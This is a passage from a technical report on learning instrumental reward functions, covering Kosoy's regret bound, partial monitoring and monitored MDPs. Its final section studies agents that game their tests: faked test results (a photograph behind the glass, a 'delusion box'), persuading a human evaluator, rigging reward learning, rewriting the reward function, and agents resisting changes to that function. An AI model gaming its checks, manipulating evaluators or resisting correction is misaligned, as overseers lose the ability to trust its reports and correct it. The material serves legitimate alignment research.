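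For the 1,000-step robot with $t_{\mathrm{est}}=4$ and $\tau=4$, assuming it loses 4 points in the worst position, Kosoy's formula below gives an average episode length of $\ell\approx21$. The robot spends about 16% of its time weighing, and it loses nearly 40 more points in early episodes with the wrong metal. It earns about 800 points, compared with 945 if it does nine weighings at the start. The algorithm keeps testing at the same rate even when the answer is practically certain, because Kosoy designed it to prove a general bound, not to suit this easy case. If the robot plans a million steps ahead, $\ell$ rises to about 167, and the robot spends only 2.3% of its time weighing.

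### Where the cube root comes from

Let $N=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. Each test takes up to $t_{\mathrm{est}}$ steps on average and may leave the agent in a bad position, which loses it up to about $\tau$. If the agent tests once every $\ell$ steps, it therefore loses about $(\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}})/\ell$ per step to testing.

Testing less often reduces this cost but makes the reward estimates worse. The average of $k$ noisy scores has an error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the agent collects about $N/\ell$ scores, so errors in the estimates cost it about $\sqrt{\ell/N}$ per step. The two costs are equal when

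$$\frac{\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}}}{\ell}=\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{N}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell^3=(\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}})^2N,$$

and each of them is then $\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}})/N}$. Kosoy's proof makes the same choice, with extra factors for the complexity of the rewards and for the logarithm:

$$\ell=\sqrt[3]{\frac{(\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}})^2}{(D_{\mathrm{MB}}+1)\,D_{\mathrm{RVO}}\,(1-\gamma)\ln\frac1{1-\gamma}}}.$$

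For perceptible rewards, *Dimensional regret without resets* proves a bound that shrinks with the square root of $(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. Leaving out all the other factors, the two rates compare as follows:

| $1-\gamma$ | Steps planned ahead | Imperceptible (cube root) | Perceptible (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.083 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.024 | 0.0037 |

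If we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound requires planning 8 times as far ahead with the cube root, but only 4 times as far with the square root.

The reason is that a test takes the same number of steps however little depends on its result. Suppose two ways of sorting differ in reward by a small amount $\Delta$ per step, so the agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ noisy readings to tell which is better. If the rewards are perceptible, ordinary sorting provides the readings, and the agent loses at most $\Delta$ on each, or about $1/\Delta$ in total. If each reading requires a 4-step weighing, the total loss is about $4/\Delta^2$. An agent that never finds out which is better may lose $N\Delta$. The hardest case is the $\Delta$ at which the agent loses as much by learning as by not learning. With $N=1000$, the loss is then about 32 points for perceptible rewards and 159 for weighings.

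This rough argument suggests that some problems require the slower rate, but Theorem 2 gives only an upper bound. A cube root can also result from a weakness in the proof. Kosoy had previously obtained a cube root for perceptible rewards in deterministic environments, and then got a square root, even for stochastic environments, by adapting a technique of Osband and Van Roy. The two-metal robot doesn't need the slower rate. Its two hypotheses are far apart, so the number of weighings it needs grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

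The bound also leaves out a second, square-root term, which depends on the complexity of the transition rules, because it is negligible as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Kosoy warns that this term might matter in practice, since the complexity of the transition rules may grow with the number of states. If each of 20 balls can be on the table or in either of two bins, there are about 3.5 billion arrangements (own example). The square-root term can also remain larger than the cube-root term until the agent plans about 17 million steps ahead, if its coefficient is ten times as large.

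### What the theorem assumes

A finite bias span rules out traps, and *Dimensional regret without resets* points out that it rules out more than that, because every state must offer the same long-run value per step. Suppose a coin toss that the robot can't influence determines whether its conveyor belt runs fast or slow forever (own example). A slow belt wouldn't be the result of a mistake, but it would mean fewer sorted balls in every later step, so $\tau$ is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. The condition also covers the experiments, so weighing a ball may waste time but can't permanently damage anything that affects the reward.

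Even without traps, learning can be very slow. In a password game from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the agent earns a reward only after it enters the right string of bits, and a wrong entry sends it back to the start. A 20-bit password takes over 500,000 attempts on average, even though a short description fully specifies the environment. Theorem 2 allows such environments, and their difficulty affects how far ahead the agent must plan before the asymptotic bound becomes informative.

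The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation the agent can use. In each episode, the agent has to update its probabilities over all hypotheses and find an optimal policy for the one it has sampled. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the time needed to find an optimal policy for an MDP without special structure grows with the number of states. A realistic agent would need hypotheses whose structure it can exploit, for instance by treating each object separately.

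The regret is an average over the prior, so the guarantee assumes that the prior describes the world the agent will face. If both of the robot's hypotheses include a scale that is always 80% accurate, but the real scale wears out and starts to favour the lighter metal, the robot will become more and more confident in the wrong answer (own example). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that real agents usually have this problem, because they can only use hypotheses simple enough to compute with, and the true environment is unlikely to be among them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens the assumption for a general class of decision problems. There, a hypothesis assigns each decision a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and nature may choose from this set adversarially, taking the past into account. The true environment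 then only has to stay within the limits of some hypothesis. Extending Theorem 2 in this way would require a separate proof.

The reward function stays fixed as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Kosoy suggests, but doesn't attempt, studying what happens when $\lambda$ from Proposition 5 also approaches 1, so that an agent that plans further ahead also values more distant responses. The existing estimates aren't enough for this, because if $\lambda=\gamma$ and $K=1$, the upper bound on the experiment's expected length is about $3N^2$, far more than the $N$ steps the agent plans ahead.

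The restriction to the current state is easier to work around, since the designer can again add the relevant part of the past to the visible state. This works as long as the number of states stays finite, so it doesn't cover rewards that depend on an unlimited history.

### The partially observable case

Theorem 2 doesn't apply to Clippy's box, because Clippy can't see the state of the contents. Kosoy chose the fully visible setting to avoid the technical complexity of regret analysis for POMDPs, and hoped to cover POMDPs in a later essay.

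Part of the difficulty is that Clippy cannot see what is in the box. Whenever the robot runs a test in the same visible state, it learns about the same unknown number, $R_T(s)$, so it can combine the results. Clippy can hear the same sounds on two occasions when the contents of the box are different. What it should expect to find depends on its whole history and on which hypothesis is true, so it is much less clear which tests provide evidence about the same reward.

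Kosoy apparently never published the follow-up. The page where Kosoy posted the 2019 essay lists later posts that link to it, the latest from April 2025, and none of their titles suggests that they cover this case. Kosoy's more recent posts are about other subjects, such as online learning in which the learner may give several answers at once. Kosoy's undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists the group's main areas as compositional learning theory, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between several agents.

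*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes instrumental reward functions as known to be learnable. Theorem 2 supports this for finite environments whose state the agent can see. For hidden states, the survey proposes future work that builds on partial monitoring, an existing theory of learning from indirect feedback.

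## Rewards that are seen only at a price: partial monitoring and monitored decision processes

Kosoy's robot has to stop sorting to find out how much reward its sorting earns. Learning theorists have studied this trade-off since about 2000 under the name "partial monitoring", and reinforcement learning researchers have more recently built and tested agents that face it.

### Two cups and a ball

In partial monitoring, a learner picks an action in each round and the environment picks an outcome. The learner has two tables that give the loss and the signal for every pair of action and outcome, but in each round it sees only the signal. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) mentions two special cases: bandit games, where the signal is the loss of the chosen action, and full-information games, where the signal reveals the loss each action would have incurred.

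Suppose that in each round a ball lies under one of two cups, and the player guesses left or right (own example). A wrong guess costs 1 and a correct one costs nothing. The regret is the player's extra cost compared with the best single action repeated in every round. How fast it must grow over $T$ rounds depends on the rules, and there are only four possible rates, ignoring constant factors:

| Rule | Class | Total regret | Regret per round |
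|---|---|---|---|
| The player may pass at no cost | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| The player sees the ball after every guess | Easy | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Guesses reveal nothing, but the player may give up a round, at a cost of 1, to look under the cups | Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ |
| Guesses reveal nothing and the player can't look | Hopeless | $T$ | Constant |

Antos, Bartók and colleagues proved this for nearly all games with two outcomes in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for all finite games in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018). The rates describe only growth with $T$. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that the constants in existing bounds for easy games can be arbitrarily large.

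A game's difficulty depends on how much a learner must lose to get information. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes this loss as heavy in hard games and small in easy games. When the ball is almost equally likely to be under either cup, a guess loses about 1/2 on average and a look loses 1, so each look loses about 1/2 more than a guess, however little the two guesses differ in expected loss. If a look lost only 0.4, the game would be easy, because looking would be the best action when the cups are almost equally likely.

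Suppose the ball is under the left cup with a fixed, unknown probability. The player looks a set number of times and then always guesses the cup that held the ball more often. Over a million rounds, looking about 3,100 times minimizes the worst-case loss, which is about 4,600 and occurs when one cup has a probability of about 50.7%. Over eight million rounds, the worst-case loss is about 18,400, which is four times as much in total but half as much per round.

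With $T=1/(1-\gamma)$, the hard rate of $T^{-1/3}$ per round becomes $(1-\gamma)^{1/3}$. This matches the cube root in Kosoy's Theorem 2 up to a logarithm. The hopeless rate corresponds to Kosoy's example with $s_-$ and $s_+$, where the agent can learn nothing.

The match doesn't prove that Theorem 2 is the best possible, because the classification uses the worst environment for each $T$, whereas Kosoy averages over a fixed prior. If every probability for the left cup is equally likely, near-ties are rare. A player who looks 577 times in a million rounds then loses only about 870 on average, and the loss from this kind of plan grows as $T^{1/2}$. A prior that puts most of its weight on near-ties brings the loss closer to the worst-case rate.

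The condition that separates hopeless games from the others resembles Kosoy's affine condition. For any two actions that could each be the best, some weighted sum of signal probabilities must equal the difference between their expected losses. In the game with looks, the player can score 1 for a ball on the left and −1 for a ball on the right, and the average score is the amount by which guessing left beats guessing right. Theorem 1 is slightly stricter because it requires an unbiased estimate of the reward itself. A hidden bonus that every action earned equally would be harmless in partial monitoring, but no instrumental reward could include it.

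*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the four classes to games whose losses are linear in an unknown parameter. Such losses are even closer to a reward that is affine in the instrumental state. But these games have no states that the learner's actions could change, just as a guess doesn't move the cups. Kosoy's robot may need several steps to run a test and may end up in an inconvenient state.

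### Paying a fee to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2016, put a fixed price on each look at the reward. They were thinking of tasks in which a person or an expensive medical test has to supply it. The agent collects its reward in every round but sees the number only if it pays a fee $c$. In the simplest version it chooses among $K$ slot-machine arms for $n$ rounds, and its regret is

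$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\mu^*-R_t+cQ_t)\Big],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to look and 0 otherwise. An ordinary bandit problem is easy in the sense of the classification, but the fee makes it hard.

The best strategy is to pay to see rewards for a while and then stop for good. If information isn't worth the fee now, it will be worth less later, when the agent has fewer rounds in which to use it. The best stopping time is hard to compute exactly. With $K$ arms, $n$ rounds and rewards of 0 or 1, the calculation involves on the order of $n^{2K}$ belief states, or $10^{48}$ for six arms and 10,000 rounds. An agent that considers only one observation at a time stops too early, because a single result rarely changes which arm looks best.

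Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed a rule of thumb. The agent estimates how many times in a row it would have to look at the reward before it preferred a different option. It keeps looking only while the total fee for those looks is below a chosen multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to the option it currently prefers. They compared this rule with three others over 10,000 rounds, with fees of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best of them, but it coped better with the change in fee.

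Krueger and colleagues also tested agents in small MDPs over 4,096 episodes. One environment is a ten-step corridor that forks at the end. Every policy has to walk the corridor, so knowing the rewards along it can't improve any decision, and the agent should pay to see only the two final states. Here, methods that estimated the value of information separately for each state did better than methods that chose one number of looks for all states. In a plain chain with a reward only at the end, the per-state methods paid too often and did worse. With a fee of 10, never paying did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was difficult and the agent's prior was optimistic. Krueger and colleagues caution that these results are not a rigorous evaluation. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) later related the problem to planning in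 an MDP whose states include the agent's beliefs.

In this setting, the agent can pay money to look, and paying affects nothing else, including its action and the next state. Clippy, by contrast, wrecks its paperclips when it opens the shutter, and the robot has to interrupt its work to weigh a ball.

### A separate monitor

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fee with a second decision process, the monitor. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank. The agent sees the states of both processes and tries to maximise the sum of both rewards, including those it never sees. In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. Nobody tells it off, but the spill is as bad as if the owner had been watching.

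They show with a small example why an agent can't simply treat an unseen reward as zero. The agent moves between states A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10 and moving back gives 2, while moving from B to C gives −1 and moving back gives 1. The agent can ask to see any of these rewards without a penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it can move from B to A without asking, ask on the way back, and believe it has gained 2, although the round trip's total reward is −8.

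They then tested five learning rules on a 3×3 grid. Reaching the goal earns 1, stepping on a penalty cell costs 10, and monitoring costs 0.2 per step. In one version the agent asks for monitoring directly, and in another it has to switch the monitor on or off with a button. Each rule settled on the same policies in all 100 runs:

- Counting blanks as zero produced an agent that walked over penalty cells without asking, then paid to see the reward at the goal.
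- Skipping every update with a blank produced an agent that always asked for monitoring, and that moved at random in the button version whenever the monitor was off.
- Learning separate values for the two kinds of reward worked when the agent could ask, but both ways of combining them failed in the button version.
- Learning a model of the reward from the occasions when it was visible, and using the model's estimate in place of each blank, gave the best policy in every version.

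The last rule provably converges to an optimal policy, given enough exploration. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any joint state to any other, that every reward is visible under some circumstances, and that the monitor never shows a false reward. The agent needs this model because it isn't given the reward function. Kosoy's agent has the reward function from the start but needs experiments because it doesn't know how the world works.

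### Why the agent must test on purpose

Many learning algorithms explore by optimism, which means they assume that anything untried is good until experience shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe a corridor where this fails. A small coin lies nearby on the left and a large one far away on the right, and the agent sees a coin's value only if it first gives up some reward to press a button. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be excellent, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it doesn't see what the coin was worth, it has no reason to revise its estimate, and it keeps taking the nearer coin forever.

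Posterior sampling can fail in the same way. If pressing the button is a bad move under every hypothesis the agent finds plausible, the agent will never press it, whichever hypothesis it samples. Kosoy's algorithm for Theorem 2 is based on posterior sampling but avoids this problem because it runs a reward experiment after every episode, even when doing so is a bad move under the sampled hypothesis.

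*Beyond Optimism* also separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each joint state. If it has tried the least-tried state-action pair fewer times than a threshold that grows with the logarithm of time, it heads for that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action it estimates will earn the most reward. To reach these pairs, it learns a separate function for each one, using a signal of 1 for reaching the pair and 0 otherwise. The agent always sees this signal, so unobserved rewards can't mislead its exploration. The method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can reach every pair from anywhere in a bounded expected time, which again rules out traps.

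The experiments compared the method with five others over 100 runs in eight small environments, each with full visibility and with five kinds of monitor. It was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs under every monitor. On an empty 6×6 grid with a penalty of 0.2 for seeing a reward, its agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, far more than agents using the other methods. Its advantage was not significant in River Swim, where a current keeps pushing the agent away from the large reward.

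These scores come from separate test episodes, in which the agent stops exploring and uses the best policy it has found. They don't include the reward it lost while learning, which can be large. In a run of 40,000 steps on River Swim, the agent was still exploring at every step when training ended, although it had already found the best policy. Regret includes these losses, so the experiments don't measure the quantity that Theorem 2 bounds.

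### Rewards that the monitor never shows

Some monitored processes have rewards that stay hidden whatever the agent does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) make the agent assume the worst about these rewards. In their example, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of going left, so it assumes it leads to the snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

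Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to observe. The algorithm therefore has two kinds of episode. In some, it seeks out rewards it has never observed, and gradually makes less effort to find those it repeatedly fails to observe. In the rest, it follows the best policy it can find, assuming that every reward it has never observed has the lowest possible value.

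This algorithm comes with a guarantee for a finite amount of experience. Ignoring logarithms, it is within $\varepsilon$ of the best pessimistic policy, with high probability, in all but about

$$\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time instead of always makes the bound 20 times as large, and the paper shows that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. The bound is far too loose to use for planning an experiment. With $\gamma=0.99$, as in the tests, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is ten billion.

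In practice the algorithm learned much faster than this. In one test, the agent moved through a grid containing a treasure with a reward of 1, a snake with a reward of −10, and several cells that also gave −10 but whose reward the agent could never observe. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time, and it needed about 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor behaved. An agent using the method from *Beyond Optimism* kept entering them, because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never received a correction. Kazemipour and colleagues note that this method would also converge if it started with pessimistic guesses, so the failure comes from the agent's initial assumptions and not from how it explores. The new algorithm did better on 43 of the 48 earlier benchmarks and about equally well on the other 5.

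Pessimism gives the agent a standard that it can meet, but it doesn't help with Kosoy's unlearnable example. If the agent never sees the reward of either action, both have the same worst case, so neither choice is a mistake by the pessimistic standard, whichever action is really better. Replacing a hidden reward with its expected value lowered the standard in a similar way.

An agent can also guess hidden rewards from similar ones it has seen. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained neural networks to do this for a robot that waters plants in a 10×10 room. The room has more than $10^{21}$ possible states, far too many to visit one by one. When the monitor covered only the left half of the room, the robot learned to water plants in both halves, and its reward estimates were about equally accurate on each side.

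They then added cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering one carries a penalty of 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. It had never seen the penalty, and the network treated cacti as plants, although the two looked different in its input. To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models from different starting points and chose a policy that did well under the more pessimistic ones. In a room with unfamiliar plants, this reduced the watering of one type from about four times per episode to less than once, while the robot watered familiar plants somewhat more. The models' predictions tend to differ for things absent from their training data, so the robot becomes cautious around them. But if an unfamiliar plant did need water, the cautious robot would let it dry out.

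### From monitored to instrumental rewards

Some monitored rewards are also instrumental. If the agent can ask to see the reward at any time and the reward depends only on the current state, then asking now and using the number shown as the score is an experiment of the kind in Theorem 1. Kosoy's definitions exclude a reward that the monitor never shows, because it is unobservable, whereas the monitored agents have to guess its value.

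The experiments therefore support part of Kosoy's picture. They show that an agent can learn a goal from occasional tests that reduce its reward, and then pursue that goal without seeing the reward. They also show that an agent may never run these tests if it explores only where it expects to gain. Both findings come from small simulated worlds, but they don't depend on how the designer defined the reward.

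These experiments don't test what is distinctive about instrumental rewards. Their agents receive a finished number from the monitor, while Kosoy's agent has to work out the value of a state from how the world responds. The sorting robot learns something about every arrangement of the balls from one weighing, whereas the reward tables in most of these experiments need a separate observation for each state and action. The neural networks do generalize from one state to another, but the cacti show how this can go wrong when nothing in the agent's experience justifies it. Kosoy's regret bound instead relies on a prior that contains the true world.

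Except for the robot, which has a limited field of view, the agents in these experiments also see the state of the environment, so Clippy's closed box remains untested. Kosoy's 2023 plan to extend partial monitoring to hidden states is likewise a plan to prove theorems. The designers attached rewards to a fixed list of cells, plants and actions, so the results don't show whether a goal survives a change of ontology.

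A simulated sorting robot with two metals, a scale and a handful of balls would be enough to test Kosoy's algorithm directly by comparing its total losses with the cube-root bound. To test independence from ontology, the experimenter could replace the robot's world model halfway through, keep the reward function, and check whether the robot still sorts by weight.

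## A photograph behind the glass: manipulation of the test

An agent whose reward depends on the result of a test may be able to interfere with the test. Clippy could tape a photograph of a paperclip behind the glass, so anyone who opened the shutter would see a clip. In a 2019 essay, Kosoy shows that agents can learn to pursue instrumental rewards, but proves nothing about tampering. The analysis of the box below is this report's own and applies Kosoy's definitions to new examples.

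### A false image that lasts one round

Suppose the agent has an action that shows it a picture of a clip for a single round and leaves no trace. If the reward is perceptible, say 1 whenever the latest observation shows a clip, the agent can earn 1 every round by repeating this action.

An instrumental reward could be the probability that opening the shutter now would show a clip. The picture doesn't affect this probability, because the experiment is opening the shutter and doesn't include the action that produces the picture. An agent with an empty box gets no reward, however often it looks at the picture.

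*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a general version of this trick, the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau. Along with each action, the agent chooses a function $d$ that rewrites the observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that maximises its observed reward will end up using the box. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the box being real, and let $r<1$ be the average reward it could earn without using the box if the box is real. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since a real box lets the agent show itself the maximum reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most $rP+(1-P)$. With $r=0.8$, the box is the better choice once $P$ exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can raise $P$ by trying the box out. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

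An instrumental reward can remove this incentive. The agent chooses $d$ anew with each action, so the designer can specify an experiment in which $d$ leaves every observation unchanged. The reward is then the score the agent would get with the box switched off, and switching the box on at other times does not increase it. If the box stays on until the agent switches it off, the experiment can begin by switching it off. This works only if the designer knows about the box and the agent can turn it off.

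### Fakes that stay in place

A photograph of a clip taped behind the glass is still there when the experiment begins. The agent can either open the box or shake it, but not both. Let $(p,q)$ be the probabilities that it would see a clip if it opened the box and hear a rattle if it shook the box. A real, loose clip gives $(1,1)$, a photograph $(1,0)$, a loose bolt $(0,1)$ and an empty box $(0,0)$. If the reward is $p$, the photograph earns the agent 1 in every round for as long as it would pass the test, even if the agent doesn't run the test and nobody looks through the glass.

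The designer can reduce the value of short-lived fakes by delaying the test. Suppose the photograph has a 10% chance of peeling off in each round, and the experiment is to wait ten rounds and then open the shutter. The photograph is then worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. But a real clip also loses value if the mice are likely to wreck it within ten rounds, and the agent now needs eleven steps instead of one to estimate its reward.

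Using both tests helps less than one might hope. If a real clip is worth 1 and an empty box is worth 0, the corner equation requires the values of the photograph and the bolt to add up to 1. At least one of them is therefore worth 1/2 or more:

| Reward | Real clip | Photograph | Loose bolt | Empty box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $q$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12q$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
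| $2q-p$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the designer has tried to punish photographs and has made a bolt worth twice as much as a clip.

The even split may still be enough to get the agent to make a real clip. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds, making a real clip takes ten, and taping up a photograph takes one. With the reward $p$, the photograph earns 99 and the clip earns 90. With the even split, the photograph earns only 49.5, so the agent makes the clip.

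More tests make the problem worse if the agent can still run only one of them on each box. If there are ten such tests, a real clip is worth 1, and an empty box fails every test and is worth 0, then the reward is a sum of ten contributions that add up to 1. At least one contribution is therefore 0.1 or less, and a fake that fails only that test earns at least 0.9. Larger fines don't help, because they reduce the reward for an empty box by at least ten times as much as they reduce the reward for this fake.

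If the agent can run both tests on the same box, the designer can reward only boxes that pass both. The photograph and the bolt then earn no reward. If there are ten tests and a box must pass them all, a fake that fails any one of them earns no reward.

However, the agent could put a bolt in the box and tape a photograph behind the glass. This takes two rounds, and the box passes both tests, so the agent earns about 98. If looking and shaking are the only ways to examine the box, then a box with the bolt and photograph is in the same instrumental state as a box with the real clip, and every instrumental reward function gives them the same reward. By Kosoy's standard, someone who still prefers the real clip has a preference about something unobservable.

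In practice, the designer would usually have left out some further test, such as trying to hold two sheets of paper together with whatever is in the box. In that case, the fake and the clip are in different instrumental states, and the mistake is in the choice of reward function. The designer can correct it by adding the test, though this makes the experiment longer.

The restriction also affects honest agents. A real clip wedged in place doesn't rattle, so it is at $(1,0)$ along with the photograph. A designer who lowers the value of photographs to 1/2 lowers the value of wedged clips by the same amount.

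### Keeping a record of tampering

A semi-instrumental reward can differ between the wedged clip and the photograph because it may also depend on the history. For example, the reward could be 0 if the history includes taping up a photograph, and $p$ otherwise. An agent with a wedged clip then receives 1, and one that has taped up a photograph receives 0, even though the two boxes will respond identically to every future test.

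The designer has to list the forbidden actions in advance and may miss some. For example, Clippy might use the manipulators to push a photograph up against the glass through a long series of ordinary lever pulls. The designer also has to decide what happens if Clippy takes the photograph down. Without a rule for this, one early mistake cancels the reward forever, and Clippy has no reason to make more clips.

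One could go further and list the permitted actions instead. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward for following exactly that policy leaves no incentive to tamper with the observations. This is the policy-matching reward again, and they concede that programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

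A reward that depends on the history also gives the agent something new to falsify. In the example of the customer's box, the reward is $p$ if a lamp has flashed red and $q$ otherwise. Suppose the lamp never flashes and the box contains only a photograph, so the agent earns 0. If the agent shines a red light into its own camera for one round, its history contains a red flash from then on, and it earns 1 in every later round. With an instrumental reward, by contrast, a false image raises the reward only as long as it would affect the experiment.

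### Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs

Hibbard proposes removing the incentive for self-deception in a different way, by computing the agent's utility from its model of the world. For example, Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares about how they really are. Watching a film doesn't change this, because a person who knows the film is fiction doesn't use it to update their model of the world.

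The proposed agent first looks for the single program $q_0$ that best explains its history, with a preference for shorter programs. The program has internal states, and $z$ stands for a possible sequence of them. The agent's utility after history $h$ is then

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

An agent that remembers taping up a photograph will have a photograph in its model. If its utility function counts the clips in the model, the photograph adds no utility, even if every future test would give the same result for a wedged clip.

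This is nearly the same as replacing a hidden reward with its expected value, except that Hibbard's agent uses the single best model instead of averaging over all models. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such a utility function must depend on the entire history, because the model does. It is therefore a perceptible reward in Kosoy's terms, and it has the same problem with regret as the expected reward.

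The approach also requires an ontology. The designer has to specify what counts as a paperclip before the agent has learned its model, perhaps with a description, some images or a table of numbers, and the agent then looks for something in the model that fits. If the specification consists only of images, a photograph of a paperclip may fit as well as a real one. Hibbard considers it impossible to define a utility function this way if the designer knows nothing about the environment. An instrumental reward function doesn't need such knowledge, but it can't use the agent's memory of how the photograph got there.

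Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues analyse it further, using a small world in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

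Such cases can be studied with diagrams that show which quantities can affect which others. An agent can have an incentive to interfere with the camera only if a path runs from its actions, through the relation between the world and the camera image, to the reward. Such a path makes the incentive possible but does not guarantee it. Lasting fakes create such a path for instrumental rewards too, because the agent's actions change how the world would respond to the experiment.

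In the diamond world, the experiment "go to the goal area and count the diamonds" gives a false result if there are fakes on the lens. A better experiment is to keep adding fakes until the view clears and only then go and count (own example), so that fakes earn the agent no reward.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that rewards computed from beliefs can solve the problem under two conditions. One is that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. An agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 might store this belief as $(0.9,0.1)$. A different predictive model might store the same belief as $(0.1,0.9)$, so a reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second. The agent might then have reason to keep its old model, or it might find beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

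An instrumental state avoids this difficulty because each of its numbers has a fixed meaning. A mixture of states can represent the agent's uncertainty, so an instrumental reward is also a reward on beliefs, but only on beliefs about future observations.

The other condition is that the beliefs contain the information that matters for the task. Training a model only to predict observations doesn't push it to keep track of real diamonds unless some possible future observation would reveal them. The condition holds in the diamond world because the agent can always clear the lens, but it fails when a photograph and a bolt pass every available test.

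Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function itself as a separate problem. An agent might rewrite the program that calculates its reward so that it always returns the maximum. Their simplest remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that a plan to rewrite the function gets no credit for the high rewards the new version would give. Some agents of this kind will still try to prevent anyone from changing the function, because they foresee that the change would lead them to pursue something else. Others plan as if the current function will stay in force, so they have no reason to resist changes. In Kosoy's definitions, the reward function is part of the problem statement, so they don't cover an agent that can edit it.

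### Asking a human

Kosoy suggests that an agent could estimate its reward by asking humans questions, which is impractical to do all the time. Asking a question fits the definition of an experiment. For example, the agent asks the owner of the box, "Are you happy with what is inside?" and scores 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The reward is then the probability that the owner would say yes if the agent asked now.

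Suppose this probability is 0.3, and a persuasive campaign raises it to 0.9 without changing anything in the box (own example). The reward triples and stays at 0.9 for as long as the owner remains persuaded, even if the agent never asks again. Persuasion is therefore a lasting fake, which the agent creates by altering the owner's mind. A trick that gets a single false "yes" earns nothing unless it would also work when the agent runs the experiment.

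*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem, in which the agent learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. A child who has adopted the goal of being a banker gets a reward of 10 for being one, and a child who has adopted the goal of being a doctor gets a reward of 1 for being one.

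Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother and gets 10. It would do so even if asking her reduced its reward by 2 and asking him reduced it by nothing (own example). Asking her is worse by 2 under either goal, but the child compares $10-2=8$ from asking her with 1 from asking him. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss according to every reward function it is learning about.

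A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function and the agent merely finds out what it is. Formally, there must be probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ for each environment $\mu$ such that, after any complete history $h$,

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

This holds if the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know what they will say. Asking either parent then reveals the same fact.

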